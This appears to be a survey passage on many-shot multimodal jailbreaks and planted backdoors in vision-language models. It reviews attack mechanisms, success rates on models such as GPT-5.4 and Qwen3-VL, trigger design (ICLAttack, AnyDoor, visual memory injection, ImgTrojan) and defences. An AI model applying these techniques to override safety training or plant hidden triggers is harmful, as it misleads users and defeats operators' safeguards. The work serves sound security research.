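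Only attackers who can write the assistant's side of an earlier conversation can use the basic version. Anil and colleagues note that developers' programming interfaces allow this, but consumer products such as ChatGPT do not.

Later work on newer text models agrees with the main finding. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The training lowered the initial probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples brought the behaviour back. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on the same assistant model.

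### A safe mode and a harmful mode

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, took the attack to VLMs and proposed an explanation of why it works. They treat a safety-trained model as if it had two modes, a safe one that mostly refuses harmful requests and a harmful one that mostly answers them. The model's output is then a mixture:

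P(answer) = λ × P(answer in harmful mode) + (1 − λ) × P(answer in safe mode)

Here λ is the prior probability of the harmful mode, before any examples. Safety training makes λ small without making it zero. Examples of compliance are more probable in the harmful mode, so a model that has just read several of them should give that mode more weight. Bayes' rule says how much more:

odds of harmful mode = λ/(1 − λ) × ratio for example 1 × ratio for example 2 × …

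Each ratio is the probability of that example in the harmful mode divided by its probability in the safe mode, given the examples before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If each of h harmful examples adds a on average, and each of g benign examples, such as refusals, subtracts b, then:

log-odds of harmful mode = log(λ/(1 − λ)) + h × a − g × b

This updated probability is called the posterior, hence the paper's title. Suppose safety training leaves λ at 0.1, so the log-odds start at log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. Suppose also that each harmful example is about 1.65 times as probable in the harmful mode as in the safe one, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds.

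Four harmful examples: −2.2 + 4 × 0.5 = −0.2, a probability of about 0.45

Eight harmful examples: −2.2 + 8 × 0.5 = 1.8, a probability of about 0.86

Four harmful and four benign, with b also 0.5: −2.2 + 2 − 2 = −2.2, a probability of 0.1

The success rate differs from the probability of the harmful mode because either mode can produce harmful or safe answers. If the harmful mode gives a harmful answer 80% of the time and the safe mode does so 5% of the time, the success rate here rises from 12.5% with no harmful examples to 39% with four and 69% with eight.

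The formula would explain why more safety training delays the attack without stopping it. Cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the starting log-odds by 2.4, which an attacker can make up with about five more examples. Another tenfold cut requires about five more. Wei and colleagues derived a similar result from the same two-part mixture in 2023, finding that the number of examples needed grows only as the logarithm of 1/λ.

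Zhang and colleagues use the formula to predict that success should rise with the number of harmful examples, their share of all examples, their strength and their variety. The predictions about number and share follow from the formula. The prediction about strength is partly true by definition, since a strong example is defined as one that adds a lot to the log-odds. The experiment can only show whether larger perturbations make examples stronger in this sense. To get the prediction about variety, they add a penalty for examples that resemble each other and assume that it shrinks as the examples cover more categories. The account would therefore be just as compatible with variety having no effect.

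### Results on seven vision-language models

Zhang and colleagues tested five open models and two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran every condition five times and used GPT-5 to judge the replies. The requests covered 13 restricted categories, from malware and fraud to legal, financial and medical advice.

Zhang and colleagues tested demonstrations with perturbed images, perturbed text, or both. They used eight demonstrations, all harmful, from four categories, and a perturbation budget of 16/255, except when varying one of these factors. The table gives the success rates for attacks that perturbed only the images.

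| Model | No examples | 4 harmful | 4 harmful and 4 benign | 8 harmful | 12 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 51.8% | 67.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.2% | 51.4% | 46.3% | 63.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.3% | 49.2% | 40.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 22.8% | 45.9% | 37.8% | 51.9% | 63.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 23.9% | 44.0% | 39.5% | 51.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% | 44.5% | 52.2% |
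| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.7% | 39.3% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 55.5% |

Adding twelve harmful examples to the prompt more than tripled the jailbreak success rate on GPT-5.4 and nearly tripled it on Gemini. The larger Qwen models were harder to jailbreak at every number of examples, but adding examples raised the log-odds of success at least as much on them as on the smaller ones. The increase was about 1.8 on the largest model and 1.5 on the smallest. This fits an earlier observation by Anil and colleagues that larger models learn faster from harmful examples.

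The share of harmful examples also had a large effect. When two of the eight examples were harmful, the success rate on GPT-5.4 was 16.6%, close to the rate with no examples. It rose to 36.2% when six were harmful and 44.5% when all eight were.

Varying the examples also helped. Eight examples from one category succeeded on 31.0% of requests to GPT-5.4, while eight from eight categories succeeded on 46.1%. In the 2024 deception experiment, varied examples worked even with the matching category left out, which is evidence that variety does more than raise the chance that one example matches the subject of the final request.

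Larger perturbations raised the success rate on every model. On GPT-5.4 it rose from 39.9% at a budget of 8/255 to 53.7% at 64/255. The larger budget allows each colour value to change by a quarter of its full range, which is probably plain to see in most photographs. This eightfold increase in the budget added about 14 percentage points, while going from no examples to eight added about 29.

Combining perturbed text with perturbed images raised the success rate only slightly. With twelve examples, the mixed attack succeeded on 53.4% of requests to GPT-5.4, compared with 52.2% for the image attack. If the two perturbations supplied independent evidence, their effects on the log-odds should have been additive.

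Zhang and colleagues also spread the same demonstrations over several turns of a conversation. An example's position makes no difference in their formula, and success rose in much the same way as it had with a single prompt. With eight examples, the image attack reached 42.5% on GPT-5.4, 40.7% on Gemini and 52.2% on Qwen3-VL-8B, between 2 and 6 points below the single-prompt results. The trends were less regular. Going from four categories to eight lowered success on GPT-5.4 by a point, and the largest perturbations in the mixed attack did worse on Qwen3-VL-2B than the next largest. Some of this is probably noise, since the standard deviations were between about 1 and 3 points.

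A single example in the conversation gave 15.3% on GPT-5.4, no better than the 15.8% with no examples in the other set-up. An attacker who can insert only one example would gain very little, at least on this model.

### How closely the numbers follow the formula

The log-odds of success in the table rose most with the first four harmful examples on all seven models, so the examples did not all add the same amount of evidence. On GPT-5.4 the log-odds rose by 0.99 with the first four examples, 0.46 with the next four and 0.31 with the last four. On Gemini the increases were 0.97, 0.32 and 0.34.

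A modified formula may explain this. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use a similar Bayesian model for text, but the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. The evidence from n examples is proportional to n^(1−α), so with α at 0.5, four examples count as two and sixteen count as four. This fits the power law from 2024, whereas long prompts would be far more effective than they are if each example added the same amount of evidence. The account by Zhang and colleagues could still hold with this change, but the toy calculation above would then overstate what the later examples add.

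A ceiling on the success rate could also explain the curve's shape. If GPT-5.4 gave a harmful answer only about 57% of the time even when fully in the harmful mode, equal increases in the log-odds of that mode would produce shrinking increases in the success rate, roughly as observed. Results for twelve examples cannot distinguish this explanation from slowly growing evidence, but results for a hundred could. The rate would stay below 60% if there were a ceiling, but could keep rising if the evidence were growing slowly.

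Benign examples are weaker than harmful ones. In the toy calculation, four of each cancel out, but in the experiment, adding four benign examples to four harmful ones lowered attack success by only 3 to 8 points, and all seven models stayed well above their rates without examples. It took six benign examples to cancel two harmful ones. On Qwen3-VL-8B, both comparisons suggest that a benign example has about a third of the effect of a harmful one. The formula allows for this, because a and b can differ, but it means that an equal number of benign examples may not offset the harmful ones. This matters for the same paper's defence, which relies on such counter-evidence.

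The printed standard deviations are hard to trust. For image attacks, the seven standard deviations for twelve examples match the seven for the largest perturbation to two decimal places, though the average success rates differ. The same is true of the condition with no examples and the one where a quarter of the examples are harmful. Independent sets of five runs would almost never agree this closely. A copying error may have caused the matches without affecting the averages, but until someone explains them or repeats the measurements, the error bars are little help in judging which small differences are real.

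### Controls and text perturbations

Zhang and colleagues perturb the final request as well as the examples. In the image attack, the final request includes a perturbed image even when there are no examples, so the 15.8% on GPT-5.4 in that condition is not the rate at which the model normally answers the same requests. Adding examples raises the rate to 52.2%. Because the final request is perturbed in the same way throughout, the increase can be attributed to the examples, but it does not show which part of them is responsible.

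Zhang and colleagues report no comparison run that uses harmful demonstrations with unaltered images. The smallest perturbation budget they tried was 8/255. At that level, attacks with eight examples succeeded on 39.9% of requests to GPT-5.4, compared with 44.5% at the usual 16/255. Halving the budget removed only 4.5 of the 29 points that the demonstrations had added on GPT-5.4, but 13 of 29 on Qwen3-VL-2B. This may mean that the perturbation contributes little on GPT-5.4 and a good deal on the small open model, but these figures don't show what happens between 8/255 and zero. The final request's image is perturbed in the same way, so a stronger perturbation may be acting through that image and not through the demonstrations at all.

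Earlier results make the plain-text explanation plausible. In 2023, the attack success rate on GPT-4 rose from 0% to 81% with unperturbed requests and no images. Zhang and colleagues could not compute gradients for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so they used images perturbed on MiniGPT-4, an open VLM from 2023. If those perturbations transfer poorly, as the 2024 negative result on image jailbreaks suggests, most of the rise on the closed models must come from the demonstrated answers.

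Zhang and colleagues define the text attacks as small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens, limited to a fraction of each vector's length. An outsider cannot feed altered vectors to hosted models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and vectors from MiniGPT-4 would be meaningless in another model anyway. The paper reports success rates for these attacks on both closed models, rising from 10.8% to 46.9% on GPT-5.4 as examples were added, but it does not explain how the altered vectors became text.

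The obvious method is to replace each altered vector with the nearest real token, but after a small change that is usually still the original word. If no words had changed, the text results on closed models would be the missing control, harmful examples with nothing perturbed, and the size of the perturbation should have made no difference. But success on GPT-5.4 rose from 34.6% at the smallest setting to 51.6% at the largest, so something in the text must have changed, perhaps through a search for real tokens like the one in the earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite for this attack. Without knowing what the closed models received, it is hard to give these results much weight as evidence about perturbed text, though they are still weak evidence that harmful text demonstrations work.

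### Whether a good fit shows that two modes exist

Zhang and colleagues tested the account in two ways. In one, they fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to some of their measurements and used it to predict the success rates in conditions they had left out, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. An attacker or defender could therefore use a few measurements to estimate roughly how well the attack will work with a different number or mix of examples.

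The S-shaped curve is much weaker evidence for hidden modes, because the success rate is an average over requests, and an average can follow an S-shaped curve even if no single request does. Suppose a model switched from refusal to compliance after a fixed number of examples for each request: two for one request in ten, four for two more, six for another four, eight for two and ten for the last. The success rate would rise in an S-shape, from 10% to 30%, 70%, 90% and 100%, even though the switching involved no weighing of probabilities.

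The fitted curve also differs slightly from the derived one. In the derivation, harmful and benign examples each contribute according to their number. The fitted version has separate terms for the number of harmful examples, their share, perturbation strength and variety. It is an ordinary logistic regression, which would suit almost any quantity that rises towards a limit. Most of the measured rates lie between 15% and 75%, where a logistic curve bends only gently, so a straight line might have predicted the left-out conditions nearly as well. The paper does not compare the two.

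Arora and colleagues did make such a comparison for text models. Across seven models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, a Bayesian curve had an average error of 0.163 on their scale, an ordinary logistic curve 0.160 and a power law 0.168. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. They concluded that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it. The Bayesian curve did better on small models they had trained on artificial text, when they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the examples and predicted the rest. Its error was 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law. The text in that experiment came from five hidden sources, so it suits the theory better than a commercial VLM does.

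In their other test, Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal vectors of Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of examples and compressed them to fewer dimensions. They then used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, to judge how many bell-shaped clusters describe the vectors best. Lower scores are better. Two clusters scored best, at 96,813, compared with 100,988 for one and 100,323 for three.

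The account predicts two clusters, but so do other explanations. The vectors came from the model's replies, and refusals and compliant answers are very different texts. They would probably form separate clusters in any model that produced both, whatever process chose between them. Prompts with and without examples might also form their own clusters. Stronger evidence would be that the share of vectors in the "harmful" cluster rises with each example by the amount the formula gives. The penalty in the score also grows with the number of dimensions kept, so repeating the analysis with a different compression would help show whether two clusters still score best.

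Bigelow and colleagues have better evidence for part of the theory because they intervened on the model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about its personality, preceded by up to 128 examples of, say, a narcissist's answers, while pushing its internal vectors along a direction computed in the same way as the refusal direction. In a Bayesian model, the push changes the prior and the examples supply the evidence, so their effects should add in log-odds, and they did. The fitted formula predicted the model's answers at push strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98, as well as how many examples the model needed before it switched.

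An ordinary curve fit gives no reason to expect that the two effects will add, so this is a success for the theory. It does not show that there are two modes, because the questions had two possible answers and the theory assumed two concepts from the start. Very strong pushes also broke the pattern, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, the push had no clear effect. Answering "yes" to a statement about one's character is also different from writing out harmful instructions. A comparable experiment on a VLM could combine harmful examples with a push along the jailbreak direction from the work on LLaVA-1.5 to test whether those effects add.

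### Whether models learn from the demonstrated images

It is still unclear what the images in the demonstrations contribute. If the model ignores them, the attack is effectively a text attack, and researchers disagree about how much VLMs use them.

The sceptics have found that VLMs learn less from examples with images than language models learn from text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and argues that many of its tests could not settle the question. In some, the examples taught an arbitrary relabelling, such as calling lions "dog", which a model can treat as a text puzzle once it has recognised the animal. In others, the examples were so unrelated to the question that they could teach only the format of the answer.

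Wang and colleagues altered images so that the correct answer contradicts prior knowledge, for example by giving a peacock three legs. A model that relies on what it learned about birds in training, rather than the picture, would answer two. They then added examples with other pictures, with each answer equally common. With sixteen examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, improved by 27.2 percentage points on the altered images but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. Learning the format would have helped about equally on both. Models of around 30 billion parameters from five families also improved, by 9.7 to 30.3 points on altered and ordinary images combined.

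With the examples in the prompt, the models also attended less to image tokens that suggested "peacock" and more to those that showed legs. Blocking the "peacock" tokens without any examples also improved accuracy, and by more than blocking the same number of random tokens. The examples seem to have made the models rely more on what the picture showed.

This is good evidence that large VLMs can learn from demonstrated images, but that ability helps the multimodal jailbreak less than it might seem. In the peacock test, the model needs the pictures to understand the examples, because the answer "five" means nothing until it sees a dog with five legs. In a jailbreak, the compliant answers are enough to show that the assistant complies, so a model could pick up that pattern while ignoring every image in the prompt. The similar success rates support this. With twelve examples, the text attack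 on Qwen3-VL-8B reached 61.7% and the image attack 65.0%.

The results for small models are the most puzzling. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained little from the pictures, and that shuffling the answers in the examples hardly changed the smaller models' results. They suspect that these models mostly learn the format. Yet in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, harmful examples raised attack success on the same two models by about 39 points. If small models learn little more than the form of a reply from their examples, a series of compliant replies may be enough to make them comply, and the perturbed images may add to the effect.

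Wang and colleagues also found that examples did not reliably improve counting when an image contained between 8 and 16 shapes, which VLMs already count poorly. The examples could bring out an ability the model already had but could not create one. For jailbreaks, this suggests that harmful examples work only because safety training leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and that a model that never learned the dangerous material would have little to reveal, however many examples the prompt contained. Running the same harmful demonstrations with clean images, perturbed images, unrelated photographs and no images would show how much the pictures contribute.

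## The case that hidden triggers can be planted without training

Harmful demonstrations and ordinary perturbed images affect every request that follows them, whereas a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. To show that an attack has planted a backdoor, researchers have to measure how often the model produces the attacker's chosen behaviour with and without the trigger. A model that misbehaves on 90% of triggered inputs and 1% of other inputs has a backdoor, but if it misbehaved on 70% of other inputs, the trigger would make little difference.

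An attacker plants a backdoor at one time and activates it at another. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, use this gap to classify attacks. An attacker plants a trained backdoor during training and activates it perhaps months later, whereas an ordinary perturbed image does both at once. Lu and colleagues argue that an attacker can separate the two steps without access to training, by planting the backdoor with an image and activating it with a word. Poisoned demonstrations could do the same within a prompt. Either kind of backdoor lasts only while the image or the demonstrations stay in the model's input, so a company could unknowingly remove one by changing its example prompts.

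### Correct examples that teach a trigger

Suppose a company sorts film reviews with a prompt that contains a dozen correctly labelled examples. Several of the negative reviews end with "I saw it on a Tuesday", and none of the positive ones do. The model may then label a glowing new review as negative if it ends with the same sentence, because it has associated the sentence with that label.

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) call this attack ICLAttack and tested it on text models in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. The attacker prepares the examples, and users only submit text to classify. Because the labels are correct, checking the examples for mistakes will turn up none. The attack success rate in these tests doesn't measure refusals. It is the share of inputs that should get some other label but get the attacker's label when the trigger is present.

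The attack's average success rate was 95.0% on OPT, a family of open text models from 2022. On film reviews, the 6.7-billion-parameter version gave the attacker's label to 99.8% of reviews with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 91%. About half of the reviews were positive, so even if all its errors were on positive reviews, it mislabelled only about 18% of them without the trigger. The trigger must therefore account for at least about 82 percentage points of the 99.8% success rate.

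The results on offensive messages are much weaker evidence, even though the success rate is higher, at 100% on all five OPT models in the main comparison. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 858 messages, of which 239 should have received a label other than the attacker's. A model that gave every message the attacker's label would therefore score 72.1%. The smallest OPT model scored exactly that before the attack, so it may already have been giving nearly every message that label.

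On the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the trigger sentence was at the end of each review, compared with 36.2% at the beginning and 19.8% at random positions. A trigger at the end comes just before the label, so the model can repeat what followed the same words earlier in the prompt. When the position is random, the model has to learn a rule about any review that contains the sentence. The 19.8% success rate may mostly reflect ordinary mistakes.

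A second version leaves the user's text alone and uses the wording around the label as the trigger. For instance, some of the in-context examples might introduce the label with "Verdict" instead of "Sentiment". When the attacker also puts "Verdict" after the user's review, the model gives the attacker's label. This worked about as well, but it affects every review for as long as the attacker uses that wording. Whoever controls the prompt turns the behaviour on and off, so a user's input cannot trigger it by accident.

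Later results suggest that the attack depends heavily on the particular examples. In *ICLShield*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran the attack on some of the same models. For film reviews, the success rate on GPT-Neo-2.7B was 33.7%, compared with the 97.9% Zhao and colleagues had reported. For news topics, the rate on GPT-J-6B was 26.3% instead of 94.4%. Other results matched closely, including on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, where the rate was 99.5% in both papers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of examples affects the attack.

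### From a word in an instruction to a robot's behaviour

In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to models that write programs for robots. The model receives an instruction such as "microwave the bread" and a few worked examples, then writes a short program for the robot. The poisoned examples cause it to add an extra function call whenever the instruction contains a certain ordinary word. The attacker wrote this harmless-looking function, which checks what the robot's camera sees. In a simulated household, the robot threw away a blue phone when one came into view.

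The attack uses two triggers, a word and an object, but the model learns only the word from the examples. An ordinary "if" statement checks for the object, in code that the attacker has already installed on the robot. The experiment is therefore no evidence that a VLM can learn a visual trigger from demonstrations. An attacker who can install code on a robot may also have easier ways to misuse it.

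With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 writing the programs, the attack succeeded in 82.5% of household tests. Without the trigger word, 7.5% of programs still contained the extra call. On a simulated robot arm, the figures were 83.3% and 6.7%. In the household tests, an adapted version of ICLAttack had a lower success rate, 62.5%, and a higher false activation rate, 40.0%.

Much of the improvement came from rewriting the examples. Liu and colleagues had one language model judge the examples while others revised them over many rounds. On an image-reasoning task, the success rate was 90.5% with revised examples and 20.6% with unrevised ones. Raising the share of poisoned examples increased both success and false activations. Google's Gemini followed the planted rule most often, at 94.3%, but also applied it in 19.0% of cases where the trigger word was absent. Liu and colleagues suspect that this model's better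 in-context learning made it apply the rule too widely.

The household test doesn't clearly show whether users would notice a change, because the robot completed only 18% of its tasks before the attack and 16% afterwards. The language model also had nothing obviously harmful to refuse, since the extra call looked like any other line of code.

### Learning the task and the attack together

Ren and colleagues explain these attacks by supposing that a model learns two concepts from the same examples. One is the task, such as sorting reviews, and the other is the attack, which ties the trigger to the attacker's answer. The output mixes the two, just as it mixes safe and harmful modes in the posterior-reweighting account. Ren and colleagues assume that on a triggered input the task concept always produces the correct answer and the attack concept always produces the attacker's. From this they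 derive an upper limit on the attack's success:

attack success ≤ 1/(1 + R), where R = P(task concept given the examples)/P(attack concept given the examples)

If the examples make the two concepts equally likely, R is 1 and the limit is 50%. As with the two modes, each example multiplies R by its own factor. Suppose the model starts out favouring the task concept by 20 to 1, so R is 20, and each poisoned example halves R. Six poisoned examples lower R to 0.31 and raise the limit to 76%. If each clean example multiplies R by 1.4, adding six clean examples raises R to 2.35 and lowers the limit to 30%.

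The proof of the limit relies on the doubtful assumption that the probabilities of the two concepts are independent. If there are only two concepts, their probabilities must add up to one, so one rises when the other falls. The limit also ignores the new input. If triggered inputs are more likely under the attack concept, then by Bayes' rule the trigger is further evidence for that concept, which could push the attack's success above the limit. The practical prediction that clean examples should weaken the attack requires only that those examples favour the task concept.

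Ren and colleagues based a defence on this prediction, also called ICLShield, which adds clean examples to the prompt. The defender does not know the trigger, so the method picks half of the new examples for their similarity to the existing, possibly poisoned ones. The other half are examples that the model labels correctly with high confidence. On GPT-Neo-1.3B, this cut the attack's success rate on film reviews from 92.2% to 36.0%. Choosing examples by similarity alone cut it to 43.9%, and by confidence alone to 38.5%, so combining the two helped only a little. Clean examples picked at random were less effective.

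Across open models and tasks, the defence lowered attack success by an average of 29.1 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for two older methods that try to remove or reword the trigger. In one of the better cases, Llama 3 8B, attack success on film reviews fell from 47.6% to 17.2%, and accuracy hardly changed. But the defence can also make a model much less accurate. On news topics, the accuracy of GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 69.1% to 51.9%, even though the attack had succeeded only 20.4% of the time without the defence. On OPT-66B, accuracy on film reviews fell by 19 points, and the attack still succeeded 76.4% of the time.

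The attack barely worked on the two closed models that Ren and colleagues tested. GPT-3.5 gave the attacker's label to 6.9% of triggered film reviews and GPT-4o to 7.2%, and some of these were probably ordinary mistakes. On news topics, the rates were 5.6% and 11.8%. The defence reduced these rates by only about 3 points for film reviews and 7 for news. Perhaps a more capable model recognises a glowing review whatever sentence follows it. Both models are old now, and newer ones may be better at learning a planted rule. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that the 95.0% average on OPT applies to commercial systems.

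Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable when the examples included reasoning. Ren and colleagues tested the BadChain attack, whose poisoned examples insert an extra step into the worked solution when the trigger is present. On school mathematics problems, the extra step appeared in 98.3% of the model's solutions and led to the attacker's answer in 69.1%. Unlike a misleading film label, which contradicts the text the model is reading, the mathematics examples give the model a procedure to copy.

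Results were weaker for free-form replies. When the planted behaviour was a refusal to answer, GPT-Neo-1.3B refused 90.5% of triggered requests but also 71.5% of untriggered ones, so it had mostly learned from the examples to refuse with or without the trigger. GPT-NeoX-20B refused 30.0% with the trigger and 10.0% without, a real difference but too small for a reliable backdoor. These tests also involve the opposite of a jailbreak, since they make a model refuse when it should answer.

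### An image that waits for a word

Lu and colleagues' AnyDoor attack plants triggers in VLMs with a universal perturbation. The trigger is a word in the question. Suppose the same pattern runs around the edge of every photograph a robot takes. When somebody asks what is on the table, the robot correctly answers that there is a cup. If the question also contains the word "marzipan", the robot says "good morning", whatever the photograph shows.

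To get both behaviours from one perturbation δ, the attacker adds up two losses over many pairs of images and questions:

choose δ to minimise the average of w₁ × loss(attacker's sentence, given x + δ and the question with the trigger) + w₂ × loss(usual answer, given x + δ and the question alone)

The usual answer is the one the model gives for the unaltered image, so the attacker doesn't need correct answers. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between activating the behaviour reliably and hiding it. Without the second loss, the image could make the model give the attacker's sentence in reply to every question. The attacker can change the trigger or the sentence by computing a new perturbation.

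Lu and colleagues plant the hidden behaviour with a pattern added to an image, because an image has many values to adjust. They activate it with a word, because someone can say a word at the right moment. They imagine a sticker on a robot's camera that adds the pattern to every image the camera captures, so that anyone who knows the word could set off the behaviour. They describe this scenario as mainly conceptual for now, and their measurements use digital images.

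On LLaVA-1.5, a border six pixels wide produced the attacker's exact sentence for 89.5% of triggered questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. Changing the whole image by up to 32/255 did so for 52.5%, using the same number of image-question pairs. The border is visible, so it suits an attacker who controls a camera or a screen better than one who wants a photograph to look normal.

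The untriggered answers also changed. Lu and colleagues compared them with the model's usual answers using two measures of word overlap, on which identical texts score 100. The answers scored 45.1 on BLEU@4, which compares runs of up to four words, and 73.1 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order. The model always picked its most likely answer, so both scores would have been 100 if the border had had no effect. The lower scores show that the border often altered what the model wrote, though perhaps not in ways a user would notice. The altered answers weren't necessarily wrong, since sentences with the same meaning, such as "a red bus on the street" and "a bus, which is red, is on the street", can overlap poorly.

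The 89.5% also comes from a favourable combination of trigger and sentence. Ten random combinations averaged 65.1%. Making the model output a command for other software, which could do more damage than a rude sentence, worked 46.5% of the time. On MiniGPT-4, the backdoor was unreliable, working on 43.0% of triggered questions, and poorly hidden, since untriggered answers scored only 12.5 on BLEU@4.

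### An image that waits for a topic

In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) made the trigger a topic that users raise on their own, because an attacker who posts a photograph online cannot count on anyone typing a secret word. For example, a user finds an attractive landmark photo posted by the attacker and asks a chatbot where it is. The chatbot answers correctly and helps with other things. Much later in the conversation, the user asks which shares to buy, and the chatbot recommends the company the attacker chose.

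The delay does not require any lasting change in the model, because in most chat systems the image stays in the conversation and the model processes it again for every reply. The perturbation is always present but has a visible effect only when the topic comes up. If the system dropped old images from the conversation, the effect should disappear.

The objective resembles AnyDoor's, with one loss for a normal first answer and another for the attacker's message on the chosen topic. Schlarmann and Hein found that an image optimized this way worked only in conversations of about the length used to compute it, so they varied the length during the computation, up to eight turns. The resulting images worked in conversations of up to 27 turns, some with more than 10,000 tokens between the image and the question. An image computed for a single reply failed almost completely after the first turn.

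The tests used Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and changed each colour value in the image by at most 8/255. The messages recommended a phone, a stock, a fictional car and a fictional political party. A conversation counted as a success only if the message appeared in response to the right topic and none of its keywords appeared earlier. The attack sometimes succeeded for every model and message, though generally less often on Qwen3-VL than on the older Qwen2.5-VL. It still worked when users phrased the question differently, but slightly less often.

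These results are more convincing than AnyDoor's because the models are newer, the change to the image is smaller, and the scoring penalises attacks that are easy to notice. An unaltered model would also almost never recommend a fictional party, so ordinary behaviour cannot explain those successes. However, each set contained only 20 images. Even a moderate success rate could be useful to an attacker with access to the attacked model or a closely related one, who can test images in advance and post only those that work.

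It is less certain that the rest of the conversation stays normal. Four people judged 95.2% of a sample of earlier replies helpful, but Schlarmann and Hein drew the sample only from conversations in which the attack had succeeded. The keyword check would also miss replies that got worse without mentioning the product.

### Backdoors in the weights

Training can plant a backdoor that directly overrides a model's refusals. ImgTrojan, a 2024 attack, poisons the training data so that a particular picture makes the model answer harmful requests. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) repeated the attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, poisoning about 1% of the training data. Before this training, LLaVA answered 35.6% of harmful test requests and Qwen answered 7.5%. Afterwards, both answered none without the picture, but with it LLaVA answered 99.7% and Qwen answered 100%. Both backdoored models would therefore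 have looked safer than the originals in a safety test without the picture.

Not every trained trigger worked this well. With the same 1% of the data poisoned and a small image patch as the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 answered 32.3% of harmful requests with the patch and 26.1% without it. With 5% poisoned, the rates were 97.1% and 0.4%. Text triggers were far more reliable than small visual ones, reaching at least 99.7% on both models. When the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 on a trigger that combined text and image, the text part alone worked 99.9% of the time and the image part alone never worked. If the same is true of in-context learning, a mark in a demonstration's text would make a better trigger than a mark in its image.

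Trained triggers can also be ordinary things. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, trained VLMs to insert a fixed phrase whenever a chosen kind of object, such as a surfboard, appeared in a photograph. Cleaning up the pixels cannot remove such a trigger, because nobody has altered the picture. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a text model produces the trigger in one of its own earlier answers. The model then answers a later harmful request that contains nothing suspicious, because the trigger is already in the conversation. The timing resembles that of Schlarmann and Hein's attack, but here training planted the rule and the result is a jailbreak.

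Training does not guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden. *Under the Skin* (2026) reports that attacks on four sizes of the open VLM InternVL-3 succeeded without the trigger at rates from 2% to 100%, depending on the attack and the model.

*Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) found that several well-known backdoors, including AnyDoor, are easy to detect. One test mixes a suspicious image with several clean ones and checks how much the replies vary, measured by how predictable the text is. Replies to a normal image change with the mixture, while a backdoor that forces a fixed sentence produces much the same text each time. This test separated nearly all AnyDoor images from clean ones. A second test deletes words that fit badly into a reply. It cut the success rate of TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8% and that of VLOOD from 93.2% to 2.9%. Both are trained backdoors that insert fixed phrases.

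Both tests rely on the output being fixed. A jailbroken model's answer changes with the request and may read naturally, so these tests might miss a triggered jailbreak. Tran and Nguyen's own attack, which also requires training, avoids detection in a similar way. Its trigger makes the model answer the attacker's question instead of the user's, so the reply still fits the picture. The first test also presumably works only if the question contains the trigger word, because an AnyDoor image without it should produce replies that vary normally.

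### Control of output and defeat of refusal

Only one of the attacks in the table below makes a model answer requests that its safety training should block, and it requires training.

| Attack | Where the attacker plants the trigger | What sets it off | With the trigger | Without the trigger | Tests refusal of harmful requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLAttack (Zhao and colleagues) | Labelled examples in the prompt | A sentence in the input | Attacker's label on 99.8% of film reviews (OPT-6.7B) | About 91% accuracy | No |
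| Contextual backdoor (Liu and colleagues) | Example programs in the prompt | A word, then an object in view | 82.5% in the simulated household | Extra call in 7.5% of programs | No |
| AnyDoor (Lu and colleagues) | Border of the image | A word in the question | Fixed sentence for 89.5% of questions (LLaVA-1.5) | 45.1 on BLEU@4 against usual answers | No |
| Visual Memory Injection (Schlarmann and Hein) | Pixels of the image | A topic of conversation | Attacker's recommendation, on all three models | Any earlier mention counts as failure | No |
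| ImgTrojan (repeated in *BackdoorVLM*) | Weights, through training data | A particular picture | 99.7% (LLaVA-1.5); 100% (Qwen2.5-VL) | 0% on both | Yes |

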